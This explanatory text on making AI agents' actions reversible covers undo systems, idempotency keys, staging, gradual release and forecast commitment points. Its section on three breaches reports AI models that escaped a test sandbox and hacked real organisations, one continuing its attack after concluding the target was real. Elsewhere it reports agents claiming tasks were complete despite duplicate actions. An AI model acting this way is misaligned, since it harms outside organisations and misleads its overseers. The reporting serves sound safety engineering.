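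Compensation often depends on someone else's cooperation, so a pricing error can be much easier to compensate for when customers have paid too much than when they have paid too little. If the agent misplaced a decimal point and a $40 kettle sold for $400, the retailer can refund $360 without asking anyone. The cost is known and the action fits R2, although the customer may have suffered other losses in the meantime. If the kettle sold for $4, the retailer has to ask the customer for another $36, cancel the order or accept the loss. Once the parcel has shipped, cancelling is no longer simple.

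### Emails and data that outsiders have read

Information that has reached an outsider is the clearest case of an irreversible effect. If the agent emails a customer the wrong delivery date, a correction may repair most of the damage, but if it emails one customer another customer's address, the retailer can only apologise. Deleting the retailer's copy of the email would not help in either case.

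Mail programs that offer to "undo" a sent message usually do so by holding it for a few seconds before sending it. The retailer could similarly hold its agent's emails for an hour. That would create a reversal window before the irreversible step, but replies would be slower.

It is less clear whether exposing data to outsiders is reversible. Suppose the agent puts the customer list in a public folder and an engineer closes the folder ten minutes later. Closing the folder restores the earlier state if nobody opened the list, but only prevents further copies if someone did. Without a reliable record of who opened the folder, the retailer can't tell which happened and has to assume that someone opened the list.

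### Software that looks for an undo

Some systems assess reversibility while the agent works. The POLAR program, from Kang and colleagues, sits between an agent and its tools and looks for a way to undo each action before allowing it. It relies on human-written rules that specify what undoes each tool's effect. An action with an exact inverse scores up to 1. An inverse that depends on a condition, such as meeting a cancellation deadline, counts only if the condition holds at the time. If an action can at best be compensated for, POLAR deducts points for whatever would remain lost. An action that permanently uses something up or has an effect outside the system scores 0.

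POLAR scores a series of actions by working backwards from the latest and giving the whole series the score of its lowest-scoring step. Steps that score 1, 0.99 and 0.855 get 0.855 together, which passes the threshold of 0.80. Adding one step with an irreversible outside effect reduces the score to 0, and POLAR refuses. A long series therefore looks no riskier than its worst step. The scores are not probabilities, but if they were, and the steps were independent, ten steps at 0.855 would have only about a 21% chance of all being reversible, while POLAR would still score the series at 0.855.

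Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. On the airline tasks, the average task score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the models. The score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and POLAR blocked it from processing returns of delivered goods more often than it blocked any other action. Customers are generally entitled to return goods, so blocking returns is a serious drawback of enforcing reversibility.

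It is also unclear why the airline scores rose. A separate test with one model used a version of POLAR that allowed only actions with exact inverses. The airline rules contained none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it gained about as much as the full system (0.087 against 0.080). POLAR may therefore have helped simply by making a weak agent do less. POLAR also never carried out the undo sequences it found, so the test can't show that they work.

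Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system that does carry out the undo. STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services without a person. Before a repair, it records the current state and calculates how serious the fault is:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive and a total crash counts as infinitely severe. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates the severity again. If the severity has stayed the same or fallen, the repair stands. If it has risen, a separate undo agent reverses the commands. STRATUS keeps them in a stack, a list in which the newest entry comes off first, along with the earlier state of whatever each command changed. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair and ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, it rises from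 15 to 30, and STRATUS returns the system to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that, between repairs, severity never exceeds its starting level, because reading data changes nothing, a repair is kept only if it didn't increase severity, and undoing a repair restores the previous state. They assume that undoing is exact and that only one agent makes changes at a time. To make exact undoing more plausible, STRATUS refuses destructive actions that it can't reverse or substitutes safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, especially when an action affects something outside the system.

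The guarantee also doesn't cover harm during a repair, because users still experience the period when severity is 30. It covers only what the severity formula measures. The retailer's misplaced decimal point might trigger no alerts, break no service commitments and leave every machine healthy. STRATUS would then keep the wrong prices, even though it could have fully reversed them.

On two collections of test problems, STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Those problems come one at a time, which makes them easier than running a live service. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten other methods, mostly AI agents, on about sixty overlapping faults in an hour. No method repaired more than 2.4% of them while they were active. In one run, the coding agent Claude Code found the faulty service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch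 before choosing rollback. Rollback was the right repair, but the test removed the fault before the rollback could take effect. The schedule was deliberately harsher than a normal hour, and STRATUS was not tested, so the result shows only that an agent with a rollback command may not use it in time.

GuardedAct, the system in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, lets a repair run automatically if its score, 1 − (B/Bmax)(1 − ρ), is at least 0.6. B measures how far damage could spread. GuardedAct calculates it by simulating the repair and adding up the traffic of nearby services that slow down or fail, weighted by how long the trouble lasts.

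Suppose the AI proposes either restarting a small service, where B is one tenth of Bmax, or rolling back a configuration that affects more than any other proposal. Of the five types of repair, a restart is the hardest to undo (ρ = 0.10) and a configuration rollback is the easiest (ρ = 0.90).

Restart: 1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.91

Configuration rollback: 1 − 1 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.90

Both actions run automatically, and the one that is harder to undo gets the higher score because it affects so little. That is reasonable if the aim is to limit harm, but the paper's name for the score, "rollback confidence", is misleading.

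A more serious weakness is that the score depends on what else the AI proposed. If the restart were the only proposal, its B would equal Bmax, its score would be 0.10 and it would go to a person. Adding a reckless alternative that nobody intends to use would raise the restart's score to 0.91 without making it any safer.

In 500 trials with artificial faults, GuardedAct restored service in 87.4%, compared with 64.0% when the AI's repairs ran directly. Damage to services that had been healthy fell from 25.6% to 5.2%. Rollbacks worked 90% of the time, up from 55% but still below the retailer's assumed 95%. GuardedAct sent 35% of its actions to people for review, while the comparison methods sent none, so human review may account for part of the improvement. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut harm from 12% to less than 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and people had to review 80%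 of the actions.

All of these trials used the same test application. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research, finds that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

### Orders that an agent places twice

An agent can also cause harm by carrying out a sound action twice. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion column about a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026, describes a hypothetical hospital agent that orders supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. When service returns, the agent still has the order marked as unconfirmed and sends it again. Not resending could be just as bad, because an unconfirmed order might never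 have reached the supplier.

Waghmare and Sufi's classes don't cover this failure, because each class describes an action that works as requested. A single order that the hospital can cancel for a fixed fee belongs in R2. But the hospital won't cancel the second order unless someone knows it exists. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests built around similar failures, distinguishes an agent's ability to complete a task from its ability to recover when something breaks halfway through.

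Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often nine recent models duplicate actions by mistake. The models used simulated services for payments, email and other tasks while the test lost, delayed or repeated their messages. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of cases, because they checked before trying again. They duplicated it in 56% of cases when the original request was still on its way, and the figure was 74% when the network delivered the request twice.

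An agent that checks too early whether an action went through can end up repeating it. Suppose an agent sends an order at noon and gets no reply. Thirty seconds later it checks the supplier's records, finds nothing and sends the order again. The original order arrives a minute after that, and the supplier now has two orders instead of one.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Until a late request arrives, the agent can't tell it from one that has vanished. If the request has vanished, the agent must eventually resend it to complete the task. But if the request is only late and still hasn't arrived when the agent resends, the result is a duplicate. Waiting is sure to prevent this only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When every delay in Li's test was 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to exactly one action in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds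 to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

The strongest models made fewer duplicates when a service gave them no way to check what had happened (13%) than when they could check (about 30%). When they couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew the answer, but when they could, they trusted what they found even if it was out of date.

In 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a reviewer who read only those reports would miss most of the errors. Compensation may also come late, even when it is easy. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer had still paid twice until the refund arrived.

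The most effective remedy is for the service that receives the order to check for an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result without repeating the action. When Li let every service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% without any other change. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

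How an agent creates its keys therefore matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. With hour-long blocks, an order that the agent resends after a day-long outage would have a new key, and the supplier would treat it as a new order. With week-long blocks, the supplier might ignore a genuine second order for the same goods. The hospital can avoid both problems by assigning each order a number before the first attempt and keeping that number until someone has established what happened.

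If a supplier doesn't accept keys, someone has to compare the agent's unfinished orders with the supplier's records before the agent resumes. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, took similar care after the Microsoft outage, according to Eurasia Review. It kept its online services closed over the weekend, even though Microsoft had begun restoring its own, and reopened them one by one as staff finished their checks.

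## Staging environments and gradual release

Errors caught in staging never reach production, so nobody has to reverse them. In the retailer's cost model, approving each action was no longer worth its cost once staging caught most errors, so the case for dropping those approvals depends on staging actually catching them. A staging environment needs isolation, meaning that nothing the agent does there reaches production. Without it, the agent's experiments become live actions that nobody approved. The environment also needs fidelity, meaning that a change that works there will also work in production, because otherwise errors pass the tests and are left for customers to find.

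Real data and live connections make a staging environment more faithful to production but less isolated from it. Many organisations therefore follow staging with gradual release. A small share of production gets the change first, and the rest gets it only if the measurements stay normal.

### Copying the code and the data

The retailer's agent needs a copy of the shop's code, a copy of its data, its own credentials and a network that isn't connected to live systems.

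Code is the easiest thing to stage because programmers already work on branches, which are separate versions of the code that don't affect the main version until someone merges them. The code host GitHub lets its Copilot cloud agent push changes to only one branch. A person has to review and merge the work, and whoever asked for it can't approve it. By default, the automated jobs that normally run when code changes also don't run until a person starts them, though customers can turn this setting off. The Copilot default is a sensible precaution because these jobs may have credentials for live systems and could change those systems before anyone has merged the branch.

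Copying a large database in full is slow and expensive, so several companies now sell database branches that use copy-on-write. *Branches*, part of Databricks' Lakebase manual, explains the method. A new branch contains only pointers to the parent's data, so it appears instantly, whatever the size of the database. The system then stores new data only where someone changes something. If an agent changes 1 GB on a temporary branch of a 100 GB database, the customer pays for about 1 GB of extra storage. The retailer's agent could delete the whole price table on such a branch without affecting the live shop.

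Netlify, a web-hosting company, creates a separate database branch for every agent run and lets only production deployments touch the main database. It contrasts this with the older practice of sharing one staging database, which easily drifts from production and gives "a false sense of safety". One person's experiment can also break another's tests. A new branch avoids both problems at first, but it keeps the data it had when Netlify created it, so it also becomes outdated if the work takes weeks.

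Branches that take few resources to create also let an agent try more things. *Introducing Consort* (2026) describes a system in which agents run all their tests on a branch of a realistic database instead of on mocks, stand-ins that return prepared answers. Consort can make several attempts at the same task in parallel, each on its own branch, and keep the one that does best in the tests.

The technology still has limits at larger scale. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these databases on work that repeatedly creates a branch, changes it and evaluates the result. Dolt created branches 25 times faster than Neon and switched between them 1,500 times faster. But as branches and changes accumulated, reading data from Dolt became between 5 and 4,000 times slower, while Neon's data operations had almost no overhead. No system could handle all five kinds of work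 at scale. These limits would hardly affect the retailer, which needs only a few branches for its price table, but they would affect an agent that explores thousands of alternatives.

Branching the database may not isolate the agent completely, because the agent also has files, programs in memory and cached information. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent working on a database from a Python session. If only the database is branched, the Python session still has outdated information about the tables. If only the Python session is branched, the agent's trial changes leak into other branches through the shared database. The retailer's agent could abandon one attempt at the price conversion and start a new branch with the old exchange rate still in memory. The paper recommends branching everything the session depends on, if necessary by copying the state of the whole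 operating system.

### Masked data, separate credentials and a closed network

Isolating an agent from the live database does not protect privacy if the agent works on a copy of real customer data, because it can disclose any address it can read there.

One remedy is masking, which replaces sensitive values with invented ones. Neon's *Data anonymization* describes a beta feature that creates a branch from production data and then applies masking rules to the columns the user selects. The user therefore has to identify every column that might hold sensitive data. If a customer typed a phone number into the delivery notes, it would stay in the branch unless the retailer had also masked the notes.

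Masking also makes the data less realistic. Neon warns that masking doesn't fully enforce the database's constraints, and recommends a special function for columns in which every email address must be unique. A test on masked data might fail because two customers have the same invented address, even though the change would work in production. A test that passes when the change would fail in production is more worrying. Real data contains surnames with apostrophes, obsolete postcodes and prices entered as text, and if masking removes these, the tests can't show that the agent's script mishandles them.

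Refreshing a masked branch also needs care. Rerunning Neon's masking applies the rules to data that is already masked, so a user who wants current data has to create a new branch. Neon warns that where customers install the masking extension themselves, resetting a branch restores the original data until they mask it again. An agent that reset its branch to undo a mistake could therefore unmask the customer list.

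The agent's credentials should give it access only to the copy. If a settings file the agent copied with the code contains a password for the live database, even carefully arranged branches give little protection. Jason Lemkin's database at Replit, for instance, was accessible to a tool that didn't need access to it. Copilot cloud agent can't run Git's own push command and has only a restricted way to submit its changes. On Databricks, permissions granted on one branch don't apply to the others.

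A closed network is meant to catch whatever the other precautions miss. GitHub puts Copilot behind a firewall by default and adds a warning to the proposed change when the agent tries to reach a blocked address. According to GitHub, the firewall restricts processes that the agent starts from its command line, but not the servers that connect it to outside tools or programs that run during set-up. GitHub also says that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and that customers shouldn't treat it as a comprehensive security solution. The default list of permitted addresses includes public registries of software packages, because without them the agent often couldn't build or test the code.

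### Previewing a change

HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes a dry run for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and other infrastructure from a written description. The command compares the current state of the live systems with the description and lists the actions needed to make the systems match it, without carrying out those actions. Agents can use such commands too. In Pulumi's *Run previews*, a user asks an agent to show how its code would affect the infrastructure before anyone applies it.

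A dry run starts from the real state of production, so it avoids the problem of an outdated copy. But it produces a list of changes, which is less informative than a working system. The retailer might learn from the list that the agent is about to replace a database server, but not how long the shop would be unavailable or whether the price table contained a misplaced decimal point.

Dry runs can also weaken isolation. Pulumi's agent, Neo, needs the same configuration and credentials to run a preview as a person would. If those credentials also allow changes, the agent could make them just by running a different command, so the retailer would be safer giving it read-only credentials where it can. Running a preview also doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews it. In balanced mode, Neo asks for approval only before it runs the command that applies changes, and in auto mode, Pulumi says, it doesn't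 ask for any approvals.

The prices customers get can also differ from the ones the reviewer sees. On Databricks, a reset copies data only from parent to child. To move changes from child to parent, a team applies them with its migration tools, which for the retailer means running the agent's script again on production. This second run builds a new price table from that day's data instead of copying the one the engineer approved. Every price may differ slightly from the approved one if the script looks up the exchange rate when it runs, and products added between the two runs will have prices that nobody has seen. The retailer could reduce this risk by fixing the exchange rate in the script and comparing the two tables after promotion.

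### Why better copies are harder to isolate

For almost every part of a staging environment, the more realistic option is also the one with more ways out.

| Part of the environment | More faithful | Better isolated |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer data** | Real records | Masked or invented records |
| **Email and payments** | The live services | Simulated services |
| **Network** | Open internet access | No outside connections |
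| **Traffic** | A copy of live requests | A few test requests |
| **Permissions** | The same as in production | Access to the copy alone |

Copy-on-write branches reduce the conflict between realism and safety for data, since the agent can work with realistic records without endangering the originals. The conflict remains elsewhere, such as in email. If the staged shop uses the live email service, a test may send 5,000 real emails, but a test with a simulated service won't reveal that the live one rejects messages with two prices in them.

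*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) shows how much testing can miss when the test environment differs from production. Pinto directed the coding agent Claude Code at a large technology company and studied how it handled eight database incidents in a system that sends marketing messages. In development, the agent could read all the code, run tests that covered 84% of its lines, and reproduce any failure that could occur with a single process and a local database. But the company's sandbox ran an older version of the software than production, and deadlocks, in which processes block one another indefinitely, appeared only under production's load.

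Five of the eight incidents depended on many processes running at once, and in all five the agent's first diagnosis or repair was wrong. Of the other three, it solved two at the first attempt and relieved the symptoms of the third. The team used production as its test environment because nothing else reproduced the failures. In one incident, the agent had to write a small program to record which process held a lock, and the team had to release it to production to get that information. Every release took about twelve minutes to pass the company's checks, and every wrong guess required another release.

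Better staging might not have prevented all five incidents, because in four of them the agent also made a reasoning error, such as misreading what a rollback command would discard. A relatively inexpensive model handled most of the work, and Pinto classified the errors alone. The study is still good evidence that passing tests in a copy of the system with little activity is a poor guide to faults that appear only when the system is busy.

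Pinto suggests replaying recorded production traffic in a copy of the system. That would make the test more realistic, but the recording would contain real customers' data, and replaying it could send everyone the same message again unless the copy used a simulated delivery service.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize the tests for repair agents such as STRATUS for usually lacking the unrelated restarts and dropped connections of a real service. SREGym adds such disturbances, along with hardware and operating system faults. The agents repaired 40.4% to 78.5% of the problems, depending on the agent and model, and results differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure.

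It is much less clear how many errors staging stops in practice. Clark and colleagues cite a claim that 43% of AI-made code changes escape testing and cause problems in production, but they didn't measure this themselves, and the figure seems too high for ordinary changes. The retailer also needs a different figure, the fraction of errors present before staging that remain afterwards. It could estimate this by planting errors, the same method it could already use to test its reviewers.

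### Three breaches from a test environment

AI laboratories rely heavily on isolation when they test whether a model can break into computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own evaluations for similar incidents.

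Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs led to unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated back to April. Each test used a fictional scenario and an environment from Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic run evaluations. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated real organisations as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

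The realism of the tests made the failure of isolation harder to notice. Anthropic points out that such exercises commonly include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance was not clear evidence that it was real. The three models reacted differently to signs that they had left the simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered early in its reasoning that the target might be real, then rejected the idea. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

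The retailer might tell its agent that it is working on a harmless copy, perhaps so that it doesn't stop to ask about every deletion. If the copy has a live connection, that instruction makes the damage worse. A better instruction would state which systems the agent may touch. Anthropic thinks that explaining clearly which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet.

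Organisations also tend to relax other controls in places they believe to be isolated. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for its public models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and that leaving them out is safe only if the environment is properly contained. Similarly, the retailer lets its agent run 300 commands in staging without approval because they can't hurt anyone there, but if isolation fails, all 300 will run in production without approval.

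Detection took about three months. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), two of the organisations didn't know about the breaches until Anthropic contacted them, and the company was still trying to reach the third. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three incidents by the next day. Occasional spot checks might well have failed, since a reviewer who read a random tenth of the runs would have had only a 47% chance of seeing any of the six. Testing the isolation takes far less effort. A short program inside the environment that tries to contact an outside address owned by the tester would reveal an open connection before the first run. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring in real time among the measures that would have helped expose the problem sooner.

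This is Anthropic's own account, and the company attributes the incidents more to the test set-up than to the models' values. It has said it is discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### Releasing a change to a few customers first

Unlike staging, gradual release tests a change in production, where real customers use it. It gives up isolation and instead limits harm by exposing only a small number of people to the change.

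Suppose the retailer has staged new checkout software. It installs the new version next to the old one and sends 1% of requests to the new version. Then it compares the two groups of requests on measures such as failed payments and average basket value. If the results are similar after a set time, the retailer raises the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%. If the new version does worse, the retailer sends all requests back to the old one, which is still running.

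Companies release software on very different schedules. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's survey of large companies' release practices, reports that Amazon starts with one machine, then one small region, and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. The hosting company Vercel moves through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with six hours at each stage.

How long a stage should last depends on how rare a fault the retailer wants to find. If a fault affects a fraction f of requests, and requests are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is

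1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one request in a thousand, f is 0.001, and the chance that it occurs at least once in 3,000 requests is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. In general, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/f requests. If the shop gets 10,000 requests an hour, the time this takes depends on the share it sends to the new version.

| Share of requests | Requests an hour | Time for a 95% chance of seeing a 0.1% fault | Failures an hour if every request fails |
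|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 100 | 30 hours | 100 |
| **10%** | 1,000 | 3 hours | 1,000 |
| **100%** | 10,000 | 18 minutes | 10,000 |

At this shop, Vercel's opening stage of 5% for six hours would also produce 3,000 requests.

Releasing a change to a small share of customers limits how many requests fail after a fault first appears, while someone notices it and withdraws the change. If that takes two hours and the fault breaks every request, 200 requests fail at 1% and 20,000 at full release. The small share doesn't reduce the number of customers who meet a rare fault before it first shows up, because on average three of the 3,000 requests fail whether they arrive over 30 hours or in 18 minutes. Gradual release is therefore most valuable against severe, obvious faults, which appear almost immediately even in a tiny group.

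The formula also applies only if one failure is enough to reveal the fault. Some payments fail even when the software works, because cards expire and customers mistype their numbers. Suppose 0.5% of requests normally fail and the new version raises this to 0.6%. If the retailer knows the normal rate exactly and accepts a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm and the same chance of missing the fault, it needs about 59,000 requests to the new version. Collecting them takes more than three weeks if the new version gets 1% of traffic, or about two and a half days if it gets 10%. Few retailers would wait three weeks, especially if the change fixes something that already annoys customers.

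The choice of what to release first also matters. The retailer could release the agent's new prices for a few products at a time. If 2,000 of the 30,000 prices are wrong and the errors are scattered evenly, a random 44 products have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if all 2,000 belong to a brand that makes no garden furniture, and the retailer starts with garden furniture, the first stage will reveal none of them. Similarly, a three-hour stage on a Tuesday morning won't reveal a fault that appears only on Saturday night.

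Some faults don't appear in the measurements. paddo cites Anthropic's April 2026 report on three changes that had reduced the quality of Claude Code. Weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations had found nothing wrong with one of them, and the problems were discovered only after users complained. Anthropic promised more gradual releases and longer waiting periods. paddo doubts that a short trial would help, because six hours with 5% of users shows nothing if the first complaints arrive three weeks later. Wrong prices may be just as hard to detect, since the only sign may be that fewer people buy kettles.

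### Letting software decide whether to continue

Large companies have used software to judge releases since well before AI agents became common. A canary is the small group that gets a new version first. In a 2018 article, Štěpán Davidovič and Betsy Beyer described Google's Canary Analysis Service, which compares the canary with a group that still has the old version and returns a pass or a fail. They estimated that it had probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They also found noticeably more serious incidents among teams that didn't use it, though those teams may have been less careful in other ways.

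Microsoft's Gandalf, which Ze Li and colleagues described in 2020, has a harder task because many releases are under way at once on the Azure cloud. It is designed to identify which release, if any, caused a new fault, based on where and when the fault appeared. For one large class of releases, its developers reported that about 92% of its decisions to stop a release were right and that it missed no harmful release. Both evaluations come from the companies that built the systems, and neither measured how well the systems judge changes made by AI agents.

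More recent figures are harder to interpret. paddo reports that the payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, about 18%, because they failed their checks. Stripe didn't say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms, so it is unclear whether the checks mostly prevented harm from faulty releases or mostly made engineers resubmit sound ones.

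Gradual release also depends on being able to reverse a change, which is difficult when the change alters the structure of a database. If the agent deletes the old price column while 99% of customers are still using software that reads it, their pages stop working and the retailer has no working version to return to. paddo advises adding the new structure before removing the old one, and keeping both working long enough to allow a reversal. The retailer's agent should therefore add the second currency in a new column and delete the old one in a separate promotion, perhaps a month later.

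### Changes that bypass the usual route

Companies often test code more strictly and release it more slowly than settings and data files. In November 2025, a change to database permissions at the internet company Cloudflare duplicated entries in an automatically generated file. The file became larger than the software could handle, and the resulting outage lasted nearly six hours. As paddo points out, the software already contained the defect, but the change that triggered it didn't go through the checks for new code. An agent that writes prices, settings or prompts could cause the same kind of failure without changing any code.

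Staged release might not have prevented every such outage. Microsoft's Azure Front Door service already had staged release and a snapshot of working settings when it failed for eight and a half hours in October 2025. According to paddo, the fault arose from valid customer settings that passed through two versions of the control system, and Microsoft had no test that covered both versions at once.

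The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a harder case because quick withdrawal did little good. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows computers and regularly downloads data files that help it recognise new attacks. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic validation let a faulty file through, and computers that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded it, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million others had already crashed. Many of them couldn't start properly, so staff had to go from machine to machine and delete the file by hand.

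CrowdStrike released its main software in stages and let customers stay a version behind, but it sent this type of data file to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of the same computers and taken just as long to react, about 85,000 would have crashed. At an illustrative 15 minutes per repair, fixing them would have taken about 21,000 hours of work instead of more than two million. Gradual release can keep the number of repairs within what people can handle, even though each crashed computer is just as hard to repair.

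A crashed computer also sends no error report, so monitoring that counted only reported errors might have shown the first group as healthy. The software that evaluates the release has to treat missing reports as a warning.

Security updates are often worth sending quickly, since a computer that waits a week for protection against a new attack may suffer that attack in the meantime. CrowdStrike nevertheless introduced staged release for these files after the outage. Releasing the update to 1% of computers for half an hour would probably have been enough to catch a fault this severe, provided someone was watching for computers that stopped responding.

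## Forecasts as actions that can still be revised

A forecast is like a staged change because its errors do no harm until something acts on them. The retailer's agent can estimate on Monday that 3,000 deckchairs will sell in the last week of August and lower the figure on Wednesday without affecting any supplier or customer. Forecasts are easy to isolate, but they are harder to check than staged changes. An engineer can look at the staged price table and see that a kettle is wrongly priced at $400, but a reviewer in July can't see August's sales and has to rely on the agent's past record, rival estimates and their own knowledge of deckchairs.

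### The commitment point

The commitment point is the last moment when changing a forecast also changes the organisation's obligations at no cost. After that, the agent can still correct the number in the file, but the retailer has already committed money, stock or staff.

The retailer's commitment point is noon on Thursday, when the purchasing system sends its orders. Suppose a deckchair costs the retailer $20, sells for $40 and takes six weeks to arrive. In mid-July the agent forecasts sales of 3,000 for the last week of August, but the right figure is 2,000. Hardly anyone buys deckchairs after that, so the extra 1,000 are surplus. The supplier's terms in this table are invented.

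| Time until delivery | What the retailer can still do about the surplus | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **More than six weeks** | Change the estimate | Nothing |
| **Six weeks, just after the order** | Cancel for a 5% fee | $1,000 |
| **Four or five weeks** | Cancel and pay the factory 40% | $8,000 |
| **One to three weeks** | Resell the shipment at half its cost | $10,000 |
| **None** | Clear the deckchairs at $8 each | $12,000 |

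Correcting the error costs nothing on Wednesday and $1,000 on Friday. Cancelling in the first week still prevents most of the $12,000 loss, but cancelling after that prevents only a third of it. The reversal window therefore lasts about a week beyond the commitment point, and only because this supplier charges little for cancellations.

An estimate that is too low can be harder to correct. If the agent orders 1,000 too few deckchairs, the retailer stands to lose $20,000 in profit, and no ordinary order placed after Thursday will arrive in time. The retailer would have to pay for air freight or disappoint its customers.

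Weekly forecasts also let an error build up. Suppose the agent mistakes a one-off promotion for lasting growth. The first excessive order arrives after six weeks and sells during the seventh, so the retailer places six more orders before it can compare the first with sales. If the product is kettles, the retailer can order less for a while and sell the surplus gradually, but this doesn't work for deckchairs in September, when the season is ending. Comparing the agent's estimates for the following week with actual sales gives an earlier warning, provided the same mistake affects those estimates.

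The retailer can pay to commit later. Suppose a nearby factory delivers in two weeks but charges $23 a deckchair. The retailer could order 2,000 from the usual supplier and wait before deciding on the last 1,000. Waiting costs $3,000 if the retailer turns out to need them and saves $12,000 if it doesn't. If the retailer can tell two weeks ahead whether it will need them, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a surplus is above 20%. This is the same quasi-option value as in the forest example.

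### Zillow's houses

The American property company Zillow made commitments that were much harder to reverse. From 2018 it bought, repaired and resold houses. It based its offers on forecasts of what each house would sell for some months later. Zillow could revise a forecast freely until it signed a contract to buy. After that, it had agreed to a price and needed to find a buyer for the house.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. In October it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of work, and on 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. By then Zillow knew that its forecasts were wrong, but it expected to lose another $240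 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mostly on houses it had already signed contracts to buy.

Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. But a business like this can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose the company values two houses at $320,000 and $280,000 and offers those amounts, when each will resell for $300,000. If only the first owner accepts, the company loses $20,000 on the one house it buys, even though a test of both forecasts would show an average error of zero.

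Zillow could resell the houses it had bought, but it had thousands of them. Each took time to repair and sell, and its price might change in the meantime. Selling many houses quickly in the same area could also lower the prices Zillow received.

### Checks before the order

The retailer can backtest its agent before letting the agent's estimates reach a supplier. In a backtest, the agent forecasts a period that is already over, using only information that was available when the forecast would have been made. The retailer might provide sales up to mid-July 2025, ask for a forecast of sales in the last week of August and compare it with what sold. The test should look six weeks ahead because deckchairs take that long to arrive, and an agent that predicts sales well a few days ahead may predict them poorly six weeks ahead.

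A common measure of the result is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |actual − forecast| / actual,

where n is the number of forecasts and Σ means adding up over all of them. A forecast of 600 when actual sales are 580 has an error of about 3.4%.

Backtesting can overstate how well a language model forecasts, because the model's training text may describe the test period. An agent that appears to foresee a hot August may have learned about the heatwave from old news reports. The retailer can avoid this by testing on dates after the model's training data ends, though there are few such dates if the model is recent.

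The agent's error means little without a simple baseline, such as sales in the same week last year. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with a standard ordering formula on 1,320 simulated single-product problems. The formula estimates average demand and its variation from past data, then sets a stock target. The researchers scored each method by its profit as a share of what a retailer would earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over.

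When demand varied around a steady average, the formula scored 0.80 and the model Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.65. Models sometimes mistook random variation for a real change. When demand trended upwards, the model scored 0.75 and the formula 0.63. When delivery times varied and a quarter of orders never arrived, the model scored 0.35 and the formula 0.15, its worst result, because it cannot recognise a lost order. Across all the problems, the best arrangement gave the model the formula's recommendation and let it choose a different order. A rival forecast can therefore improve the agent's orders as well as test them.

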